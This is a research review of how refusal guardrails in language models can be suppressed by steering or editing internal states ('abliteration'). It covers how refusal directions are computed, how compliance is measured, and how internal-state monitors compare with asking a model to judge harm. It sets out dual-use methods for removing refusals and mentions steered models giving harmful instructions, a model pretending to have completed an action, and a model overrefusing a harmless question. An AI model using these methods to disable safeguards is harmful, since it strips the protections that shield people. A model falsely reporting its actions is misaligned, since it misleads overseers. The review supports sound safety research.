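# Overriding language model guardrails through internal states, and what it means for agents that use tools

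## What guardrails and internal states are, and who can change them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Before releasing a model, a company usually trains it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into somebody's mailbox, and often adds further checks around the model. In this report, a guardrail is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, whether it is trained into the model or built into the software around it.

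A model's internal states are the long lists of numbers it computes, layer by layer, as it works through a request. Since 2024, researchers have altered those numbers, or the stored numbers that produce them, to see whether a model's guardrails hold. One kind of guardrail, the trained habit of refusing, often stops working when they do this. That result comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. There is much less evidence on hosted models, which run on their provider's servers and which users reach only through an interface. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) ran all their tests on one open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They explain that they could not evaluate proprietary models the same way because those models do not expose their reasoning in unaltered form.

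When a company connects a language model to tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, the model becomes an agent that can act in several steps. If an agent stops refusing harmful requests, it may send a harmful message itself, whereas somebody would still have to use the text a chatbot produces.

### Three kinds of guardrail

Trained refusal is a model's habit, acquired in training, of declining harmful requests. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers usually train this habit by having people rate the model's outputs, then training the model to produce more of the kind they rated well. Developers also attack their own models and train them to withstand those attacks, though attackers keep finding new ones. The habit is stored in the model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how it processes all text, including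 when it translates a letter or writes code.

An outer filter is a separate classifier or rule that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. Many of these filters are language models. *AgentRedBench* (2026) lists four well-known ones, including Llama Guard and WildGuard, and notes that their developers trained all four on chat-style text rather than tool output. A filter may therefore do well on questions and answers but have had little training on the web pages and emails that an agent reads. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that they require extra computing and that some attacks get past them.

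The remaining kind of guardrail limits what an agent may do, whatever it writes. A sandbox cuts the agent off from all or most of the outside world. A permission system can let it read a calendar but not send mail. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that some developers make the user confirm an agent's plan before it acts. These limits have drawbacks. An agent fully cut off from the outside world cannot book a flight, and people who approve plans all day tend to trust the agent too much.

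Changing a model's internal states directly affects its trained refusal, because the model computes the refusal from those states. It does not change an ordinary outer filter, which has its own weights and may still block a harmful answer from the altered model. *Safe responses matter* (2026), however, describes a filter that applies a small classifier to the main model's hidden states at each layer and releases an answer only if more than half of the classifiers classify it as safe. Altering those states also changes this filter's input, and only a test could show whether the filter would then let more or fewer answers through.

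Limits on action are the guardrails that depend least on the model's internal states. If a sandbox has no internet connection, changing those states will not give it one. Altered states can still make an agent attempt things it would otherwise have declined, and whether the limits stop it then depends on how well they were built.

### From text to internal states

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. That list, or vector, is the token's state before the first layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into how such models compute, set out what happens next in the transformer, the design behind most current chatbots. Each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the state at the word "bank" can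 take in the word "river" a little earlier. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. Both parts add their result to the state. Leaving aside some rescaling, the state after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the state midway through the layer, with the contribution of attention already in it. After the last layer the model converts the final state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and goes round again.

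Each layer adds to the state, so the state after layer 20 is the starting vector plus everything the first 20 layers have written. If somebody adds another vector after layer 12, it stays in the sum, and every component from layer 13 onwards works on a state that contains it, although a later layer may happen to write something that cancels it. This matters for the experiments because a small intervention in the middle of the model can affect everything after it.

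Knowing which vector to add is harder. A single number in the state seldom has a single meaning, because individual units often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to people. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are patterns across all the numbers that represent a concept or a behaviour. The refusal direction is the average difference between the model's states on requests it refuses and its states on requests it accepts. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that moves a model towards or away from refusal need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

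Steering means changing a model's internal states along a chosen direction while it runs. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses a landscape analogy to compare steering with older ways of changing a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning, which is further training, reshapes the ground, a prompt changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path. Steering leaves the stored weights unchanged, so someone has to apply it every time the model runs, and the original behaviour returns when they stop. The paper therefore classes steering as easy to reverse and fine-tuning as hard.

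A change to the weights lasts, so every later run computes altered states with no further intervention. Anyone who downloads the altered file gets the new behaviour, even without knowing how it was produced. This report calls both routes "refusal removal" when they suppress trained refusal. The press calls the form that changes the weights "abliteration".

### Who can change what

Security researchers describe access to a system as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, and white-box access covers the weights, the internal states and the freedom to train the model further. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to being able to crash a car, and white-box access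 to being able to inspect every component as well. The table applies these categories to the people who might want to change a model's behaviour.

| Who | What they can alter | Reach into trained refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A user who types | The text that goes in | Only through wording |
| A developer on an interface | Text, the settings on offer, sometimes limited further training; also the tools and permissions of an agent they build | Through wording, and through whatever training the provider allows |
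| Someone who holds the weights | Weights, internal states and all the software around the model | Direct, passing or lasting |
| The company that hosts the model | The same, for every user at once | Direct, passing or lasting |
| Someone who tampers with the hardware | Numbers in the memory of the machines they reach | Direct in principle |

Every user changes a model's internal states, because different words produce different states, but a user cannot choose those states. A developer who uses the model through an interface has somewhat more control. *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open-Source Models* (2025) explains that some interfaces show the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, or let a customer train a small add-on, but the provider decides which options exist.

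People gain much more control over a model when they have its weights. Bengio and colleagues give Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of models that people can download and run on their own computers. A person who does so decides whether to run a filter and which tools to connect. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) concludes that control mechanisms therefore cannot constrain what goes into such a model or what comes out of it. All three kinds of guardrail then depend on the same person. Open-weight models rely heavily on trained refusal because it is the only guardrail that comes with the download, and the developer cannot recall the copies if the refusals turn out to be weak.

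A hosting company has the same powers over its own model and uses them under its own rules, but a thief who copied the weights would gain those powers without being bound by the rules. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, but they cite research indicating that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

While a model runs, its weights and internal states are stored in the memory of physical machines, so a person who could alter the right part of that memory could change the model without having a copy of it. Bengio and colleagues expect that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years.

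Outside testers also need a place in this scheme, since most of what the public could learn about hosted models would have to come from them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access matched to the risk, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. The lowest level might be enough for a minor update, and the middle one for a model with a large jump in ability. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* describes a compromise called de facto white-box access, in which the tester may indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. This could in principle let an outsider try steering on a hosted model while protecting the company's property.

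### How tests count refusals

The usual measure in these experiments is the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out instead of refusing. A person or a program has to judge whether each answer is a refusal, and the simplest programs search for stock phrases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), the study that started much of this work, used a list of twelve, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and counted an answer as a refusal if any of them appeared anywhere in it. It also reported a second score, based on whether a safety classifier labeled the answer safe. The two scores measure different things. For example, gibberish contains none of the stock phrases, so it counts as compliance on the first score, but the classifier may label it safe on the second.

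In an appendix, Yang and colleagues compare phrase matching and a classifier with hand labels for 50 responses. Phrase matching agreed with the hand labels in 68% of cases and the classifier in 86%. Phrase matching recognised every answer that complied but only 36% of the refusals, or 9 out of 25 given the even split that the figures imply. If the model refused every request and phrase matching kept missing refusals at that rate, the measured compliance rate would still be 64%. The classifier's accuracy was much more even, at 88% for compliant answers and 84% for refusals. Fifty responses from one model is a small sample, but it is enough to cast doubt on a high compliance rate measured by phrase matching alone.

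Larger comparisons also found errors in phrase matching, though less extreme ones. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), keyword matching correctly classified 77.5% of 200 responses from 32 models but missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. On a different test set, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that string matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of responses and a classifier on 96.3%. The scorer in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) agreed with human labels 80% of the time but counted too many refusals instead of too few, so readers cannot correct every phrase-list rate by a fixed amount.

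Even careful human judges need rules for answers that fall between refusal and compliance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) set written rules before a language model used them to classify several thousand answers. A soft deflection that gives the user nothing to act on counts as a refusal. So does an answer that stays on the harmful topic but leaves out the usable specifics. A bare request for clarification counts as ambiguous. Another team could reasonably count on-topic answers without usable specifics as compliance and report a higher compliance rate from the same answers.

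Allowing repeated attempts inflates the success rate further. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) collected 100 answers from a model to each of 50 requests. Every request had at least one answer without a refusal phrase, so the measured success rate was 100%. Manual inspection put the rate at about 42%, and some of the supposed successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. The 42% is one author's informal judgement, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain.

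A model may also make a real attempt to answer and do it badly. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) had already found that most earlier automatic scorers rated attacks too highly, because they rewarded models that were willing to answer but unable to give anything useful. Answer quality is hard to measure on dangerous topics, since few people can check whether instructions for a weapon would work, and nobody should try them out. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues instead trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, then applied eight methods of getting past a refusal and marked the answers. The models answered, but often worse than before, with accuracy falling by up to 92%. The drop varied by method and subject, so this figure is not an estimate for any particular way of removing refusals.

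An agent can appear to comply with a request that it lacks the ability to carry out. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) found that some models with their refusals removed pretended to comply regardless of their ability, and describes one that claimed to have completed an external action it had no means of taking. A scorer that reads only the text would count this as full compliance. Testers therefore have to check the mailbox or the file system to find out what an agent did. To find out what removing the refusals added, they have to measure the safety gap, which is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

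## Refusal as a direction in the model's internal state

The idea that a chat model's refusals depend on one direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues (June 2024). Earlier researchers had found directions that represented sentiment, humour or truth, and had steered models along them. Arditi and colleagues tested whether refusal worked the same way, and concluded that a single direction was enough in all 13 chat models they studied.

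### A difference between two averages

The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, recorded its internal states, averaged the states in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Averaging cancels much of what varies from one request to the next, such as topic or length, and keeps what consistently separates the two groups. The formula compares harmful requests with harmless ones, whereas the refusal direction is supposed to separate refused requests from accepted ones. Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and accept nearly all harmless ones, so the two comparisons usually give similar results.

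A real state contains thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose a model's average state is (5, 5) on requests it refuses and (2, 1) on harmless requests. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8). A state's score along this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The refused average scores 7 and the harmless average scores 2, so the midpoint is 4.5. Assume this toy model refuses whenever the score is above the midpoint.

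A harmless request produces the state (3, 1), which scores 2.6, so the model answers. If somebody adds twice the direction, the state becomes (4.2, 2.6), which scores 4.6, and the model refuses even though the wording of the request has not changed. Suppressing a state's component along the direction makes the model answer a request it would otherwise have refused.

In a real model, the later layers compute with the altered state rather than applying an explicit midpoint rule, so researchers have to run the model to see whether it refuses.

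### The tests and their results

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. Their developers had used two approaches to safety training, so the result does not depend on just one of them. For each model, the calculation produced many candidate directions, because the states differ between layers and between positions in the text. The researchers kept the candidate that worked best on a separate set of requests, so they chose it partly for its effect on refusals. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that such a direction exists.

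The unaltered models refused almost all of 100 harmful requests. When the refusal direction was suppressed, they refused much less often and produced answers that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse on a set of 100 harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, was asked for three health benefits of yoga and replied that it could not provide them because yoga could be dangerous.

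Each test makes up for a weakness in the other. Suppressing a direction might stop refusals just by damaging the model, and adding one might produce refusals that have little to do with how the model normally refuses. Arditi and colleagues took the two results together as evidence that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

They also used standard exams to check whether the change had damaged the models. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 instead of 79.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 90.8 instead of 91.2 on a set of school mathematics problems. For all but two of the 13 models, the differences on such exams were within the margin of error. But suppressing the direction apparently changed a little more than refusal, because scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. The researchers point out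 that TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models tend to refuse.

A further comparison, on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, gave less uniform results. The altered Qwen models complied with 78% to 84% of the requests. The three altered Llama 2 models complied with only 22.6%, 6.9% and 4.4% when the test included their default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's text. Without it, they complied with 79.9%, 61.0% and 62.9%. The Llama 2 prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but a follow-up analysis suggested that its content did not fully explain the gap between the two model families. These results count against the strongest reading of the single-direction claim, because if the direction were strictly necessary for refusal, a system prompt should not have been able to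 restore so much of it.

The researchers claimed less than their title might suggest. They described the work as an existence proof and said that their method of extracting the direction relied on several rules of thumb. They warned that the result might not hold for untested models, especially larger and proprietary ones, and that every measure of coherence they had used was flawed. They also did not know what the direction represented. They named it the "refusal direction" for its effect, but it might equally represent "harm" or "danger".

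### Why training might concentrate refusal

The examples that developers use for safety training plausibly explain why refusal depends so heavily on one direction, even though it covers everything from fraud to bomb-making. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) observes that phrases such as "Sorry" and "I cannot" consistently appear within the first few tokens of the safe answers in such data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) adds that a boilerplate refusal often comes before any explanation, and argues that training links this boilerplate to superficial features of harmful prompts. If the answers to thousands of different requests all start with the same few words, a model can fit this data with one internal signal that makes those words likely, rather than a separate signal for each kind of harm.

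Successive versions of OLMo, an open model, give this explanation some support. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) computed the direction at each stage of the model's training. The base version, which had only learned to predict text, seldom refused, and suppressing the direction had little effect. After the first round of training on example answers, the model refused nearly all the selected prompts and had a working refusal direction. Suppressing it had a larger effect in later versions, while the direction stayed closely aligned with the final one. But the versions differ in data, training objectives and history, so the comparison cannot show which of these produced the direction. The paper also reports that more varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to suppress, as the explanation would predict.

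Other evidence suggests that safety training may strengthen a tendency to refuse that base models already have. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Faaiz Joad, Majd Hawasly and colleagues, cites work by Kissane and colleagues (2024) in which base models refused a substantial number of requests. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took a direction from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and added it to a version with further training. The trained version then refused 85% of inputs, more than the base model did under the same intervention. The same direction worked less well on the fully trained chat version. Training clearly shapes the refusal direction, and repetitive wording is a good candidate for why it is so concentrated. But these studies don't establish how much of the direction training creates and how much it amplifies.

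### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Models mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the difference between the average internal states for the two groups could represent either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two properties by collecting harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, then checking which states these resembled most. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

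At the last token of the user's request, the mistakes grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request the model accepted still resembled other harmful requests. A chat model also receives a few formatting markers after the request, which show where the user's turn ends. At the last marker, the same mistakes grouped by refusal. Much of the refusal signal seems to form only after the request ends, since leaving the markers out lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2.

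The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the markers. In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two was around 0.1, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. Adding either direction could nonetheless make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the highest refusal rates were 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

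Both directions could cause refusals, so the researchers needed a task in which the two would have different effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No", which is also a word associated with refusing. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, reversing the harmfulness direction produced "No", but reversing the refusal direction did not.

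This is stronger evidence than the groupings, because the researchers changed the states and saw opposite results. Even if the refusal direction merely makes negative words more likely, that would fit the paper's account, in which this direction mainly carries surface signals of refusal and has little influence on how the model classifies the request.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the models to accept harmful requests, using 50 to 400 examples. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their internal signal for harm hardly changed. Some prompts that get past refusals through wording alone similarly lowered the refusal signal without removing the harm signal. In some cases, however, persuasive rewording made harmful requests look harmless internally as well. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which is useful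 for monitors that read internal states.

Harmfulness directions also varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. The training data could produce this pattern, because the harms in the examples differ much more than the wording of the refusals.

Some evidence separates the two concepts less clearly. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) translated the effect of refusal steering on individual parts of a model into the words it made more likely. These included words for prohibition, such as "forbidding", and words for harm, so they concluded that steering mixes the two. This is not surprising, because they derived their directions from the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests that Arditi and colleagues used. They also chose which words to show from longer lists, which makes this weaker evidence than a test in which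 the two directions produced opposite answers.

### One direction or several

The phrase "a single direction" can refer to control (one direction is enough to switch refusals on and off) or to representation (the model encodes refusal along that direction and no other). The 2024 experiments tested control, and the toy model shows why their success does not settle how a language model represents refusal.

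We can also push the harmless request's state, (3, 1), along (1, 0) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between these directions is 0.6, so each unit of the push raises the refusal score by 0.6. After 3.2 units the state is (6.2, 1), which scores 4.52, and the model refuses. Any direction that has a positive cosine with (0.6, 0.8) will produce refusals if the push is long enough, so the refusals alone don't show that (1, 0) is the refusal direction.

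Joad and colleagues found something similar in real models. They computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. They then added each direction in turn to the model's internal state. The test set was built so that the unaltered model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, every direction raised both refusal rates above 90%. One exception in Qwen 7B was the direction for incomplete questions, which left both rates at about half.

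The 11 directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced than in how often they produced one. Adding the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced statements that it was not human, while adding the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. The researchers looked for a cause with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small core of features common to many categories and a long tail of features specific to certain subjects or styles. Adding any of the directions probably makes many of the core features more active, which would explain why the refusal rates were so similar.

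Suppressing the direction for safety refusals largely eliminated those refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Suppressing a direction computed from all 11 categories had a broader effect, reversing between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals in the three models.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tried to count the directions more formally. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably switch it on and off. Adding directions should improve control up to that number and make little difference beyond it. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in two fairly small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and counted a change as successful only if the answer was still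 coherent.

For safety refusals, one direction was enough and adding more brought little improvement, consistent with the 2024 study. Distinct directions also achieved comparable results. The researchers built their sets of directions by three mathematical methods, all of which gave effective control in Qwen and two of which did in Llama. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise compared a direction from a trained classifier with one from a single autoencoder feature. The two directions moved the internal states to different places but had indistinguishable effects on behaviour.

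According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones containing infinitely many directions, each of which could control refusal. They also argued that geometry alone cannot show whether two directions belong to separate mechanisms, because a model's later computations are partly nonlinear and can combine perpendicular directions.

Wang and colleagues failed to control refusal in general contexts, even with five directions. They asked each model a harmless question, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion, and instructed it to refuse everything. Suppressing the directions did not stop these refusals in Llama. It altered them in Qwen, but the answers began to lose coherence. The directions that controlled safety refusals also had little effect on these instructed refusals.

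The methods failed on general refusal with five directions, but a small set that works may still exist. The safety directions came from harmful and harmless requests, while the general ones came from refusing and helpful answers to the same harmless request. This change of method could explain some of the difference in results. When a model refuses because of an instruction in its prompt, it may also depend on whatever it uses to follow instructions of any kind.

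Refusals for lack of knowledge are much closer to safety refusals. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In a typical set, one question might ask for the phone number of a person who does not exist, and another for a real person's private number. The other two were controls with nearly the same wording that called for an ordinary answer. The researchers kept only the sets that all six models handled as intended, so the results describe clear cases and may not apply to borderline ones.

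The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. The paper also reports that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along a common direction halfway between them. This second range follows geometrically from the cosines, so it isn't independent evidence that the directions are similar.

A separate test found that the overlap was asymmetric. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise one kind of refusal from internal states and tried them on the other. Classifiers trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but those trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The two kinds also diverged sharply in the last layers, where safety refusals became associated with words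 such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues call this pattern "commit-then-specify", because the model first selects refusal and then the grounds for it. Their steering tests fit this account, but the effect was strong only in Llama. It was moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma.

These studies examine different kinds of refusal, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Asking about a nonexistent person produces an internal state much like that of a safety refusal, but ordering the model to refuse everything apparently does not. The refusal direction can also differ between languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the direction for Belarusian closely matched the English one, while the direction for Bashkir was almost perpendicular to the English one at the same layer and had almost no effect on English requests. The refusal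 signal for Bashkir peaked in later layers, so comparing directions at a single layer can miss a signal that exists in others.

A direction nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction can sometimes still influence refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) examined a direction that represents a compliant persona. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, yet adding it suppressed refusals. Simple cancellation would need a cosine close to −1, so the paper rules it out. The paper instead places refusal downstream of persona, so changing the persona affects what the model later computes about refusing.

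The 2024 claim that a single direction controls refusal has held up well for safety refusals in open chat models, but it is too simple as an account of how models represent refusal. Several directions give the same control, and some other kinds of refusal respond only partly or not at all. A defender who protects one known direction may therefore leave equally effective ones exposed.

### Which parts of the model carry the effect

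If different directions have the same effect, they may act through the same parts of the model. Cheng and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They compared steered and unsteered runs and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the change in the output. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the steering effect.

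A repeat of the analysis in Gemma and Llama used directions obtained in three ways, one from averages and two through training. The cosines between these directions were low, from 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of important connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a set identified with one direction also worked for the others. A random set of connections twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. The directions also contained a lot of redundancy, since setting 85% to 96% of their numbers to zero preserved most of the effect.

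The researchers also tested which operations inside the model steering depends on. Attention computes scores that determine which earlier positions the model reads from, and values that determine what it copies from them. When the researchers held the scores at their unsteered level, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average. It lost 64% when they held the values fixed instead. Removing steering's direct influence on the MLPs reduced the effect by about 45%. So steering mostly changes what information the model passes along and hardly changes which positions it reads from.

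An attack through text can also weaken this signal. Arditi and colleagues examined one string of characters that stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing when it followed a harmful request. The string sharply reduced the state's component along the refusal direction, to about the level of a harmless request, whereas random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to that component normally attended to the request, but with the string in place they attended mainly to the string. The researchers studied only this string in one small model and did not claim to have explained such attacks in general.

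Cheng and colleagues steered each model at a single layer, left the workings of the MLPs largely unexplored, and traced connections only where steering had succeeded. Their analysis therefore explains less about why steering sometimes fails than about how it spreads through a model when it works.

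## The same effect across many kinds of model

The 2024 refusal study covered a single behaviour in 13 chat models, all of which write from left to right. Later work has covered more behaviours and more kinds of model. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, searched for concepts in ordinary chat models, models that reason before they answer, and vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *Science* published this work in February 2026. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested refusal steering on models that generate text by filling in blanks.

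### Learning a vector for any concept

Suppose the researchers want a vector for the fear of marriage. They give the model two sets of prompts that ask for its thoughts on general statements, such as "Truth is objective". The prompts in one set also begin with an instruction to speak as someone who is afraid of marriage. The researchers record the model's internal states for both sets and train a predictor to detect, from a state alone, whether the prompt included the instruction.

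Their predictor is a recursive feature machine, an algorithm that Belkin and Radhakrishnan had introduced earlier. If $f(h)$ is its output for a state $h$, the gradient $\nabla f(h)$ is the direction in which that output rises fastest. The algorithm combines the gradients for all $n$ examples in a matrix:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top}$$

It then retrains the predictor with more weight on the directions that matter most in $M$, and repeats. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of $M$, the direction the predictor is most sensitive to on average. Each layer has its own vector. Adding the vector to the model's states strengthens the concept, and subtracting it weakens the concept.

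A vector of this kind can override the plain wording of a prompt. In one test, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B about the accomplishments of Cam Newton, an American football player, while steering it towards Isaac Newton. The model described Cam Newton as an English mathematician who wrote the *Principia*.

The main test covered 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives examples of each: fears (of marriage, insects or buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful), fondness for a place (Boston) and personas (Ada Lovelace). According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 training examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor.

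The method also worked in Chinese and Hindi, and Beaglehole and colleagues describe the concept vectors as highly transferable between languages. But these are two of the world's most widely spoken languages, and vectors may not transfer as well for languages that are rare in training data. The refusal direction for Bashkir, for example, had almost no effect on English requests.

### Refusal and monitoring

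The researchers treated refusal separately from the five classes. When they weakened the concept of refusal, models answered requests they would normally decline. UC San Diego reports that one model gave instructions for using cocaine, and MIT News mentions instructions for robbing a bank. These examples show that steering can produce a harmful answer, but they don't measure how often it does, so the compliance rates from 2024 are still the better evidence for ordinary chat models.

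A steered model produced Social Security numbers. In the 2025 preprint, the researchers report that verification services judged ten in a row to be valid, but UC San Diego says it is unclear whether the numbers were real or fabricated.

For monitoring, the researchers read the internal states without changing them. They measure how strongly a concept is present at each layer, and a small classifier combines the measurements. They compare these classifiers with the simpler method of asking a model to judge the text. The comparison uses the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and is high only if a monitor catches most of the bad cases and raises few false alarms.

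The largest gains came on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents. The best classifiers scored 0.815 on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, 0.850 on those of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.788 on those of Gemma 2 9B. When asked directly, the same three models scored 0.575, 0.426 and 0.023. Gemma's score is so low that it must have missed nearly every harmful case or raised almost nothing but false alarms. The classifier scores overstate the method's performance a little, because each is the best of several. The weakest of the researchers' own classifiers on the smaller Llama scored only 0.564.

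The advantage was much smaller for dishonest answers, ranging from 0.045 in the smaller Llama to 0.001 in Gemma. On toxic messages, the best classifier scored 0.754, well above GPT-4o (0.544) but slightly below a model built for that benchmark (0.772). So there is good evidence that monitoring internal states works better than relying on a model's own judgement for harmful agent tasks, but very little that it does for dishonesty.

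The same vectors can also correct a model. Beaglehole and colleagues report that steering can reduce misaligned behaviour, including deception. In the preprint, they also steered a model towards hallucination, and it produced a pseudo-mathematical estimate of the percentage of forest fires that cause earthquakes. Subtracting a vector for deception should make a model less deceptive, but the researchers explain that a good detection score does not guarantee this.

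Their example is translation, and a toy version with two numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose three English sentences have the states (0, 0), (4, 0) and (8, 0), and their Chinese translations have (3, 1), (7, 1) and (11, 1). A detector needs only the second number, which is 0 for English and 1 for Chinese. But turning an English state into its translation means adding (3, 1), which mostly changes the first number. The two languages overlap when measured along (3, 1), so a detector would not pick that direction. In the experiments, vectors learned for detection nevertheless worked for steering. The researchers call the reason a fundamental open question.

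### Are larger models easier to steer?

Beaglehole and colleagues found that newer and larger models were more steerable. If this applies to refusal too, trained refusal will protect open-weight models less as they improve. But the finding comes from comparisons across hundreds of concepts, and later work from Radhakrishnan's own group suggests that the results of such comparisons depend heavily on the method used.

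*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) repeated the 512-concept test on Llama 3.1 8B. With the states read at the original position in the prompt, steering succeeded for 49.3% of the concepts, including 99% of moods but only about 10% of fears. Reading the states at a different position raised the rate for fears to about 75%. A rule that chose the position separately for each layer raised the overall rate to 78.2%, and further changes raised it to about 95%.

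The model and the concepts were the same, so the first result greatly understated how steerable this model was. A small model may therefore score below a large one only because the chosen method suits it less well. *SteeringControl* (2025) compared five popular methods on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and also found that success depends on the combination of method, model and behaviour.

Different models also represent the concepts in different layers. Davarmanesh and colleagues found the strongest signals in the middle layers of the 8-billion-weight Llama. In larger models, a small subset of layers carried most of the signal, towards the front in Llama 3.3 70B and towards the back in two Qwen2.5 models. A safeguard that monitors particular layers in one model may therefore need redesigning for another.

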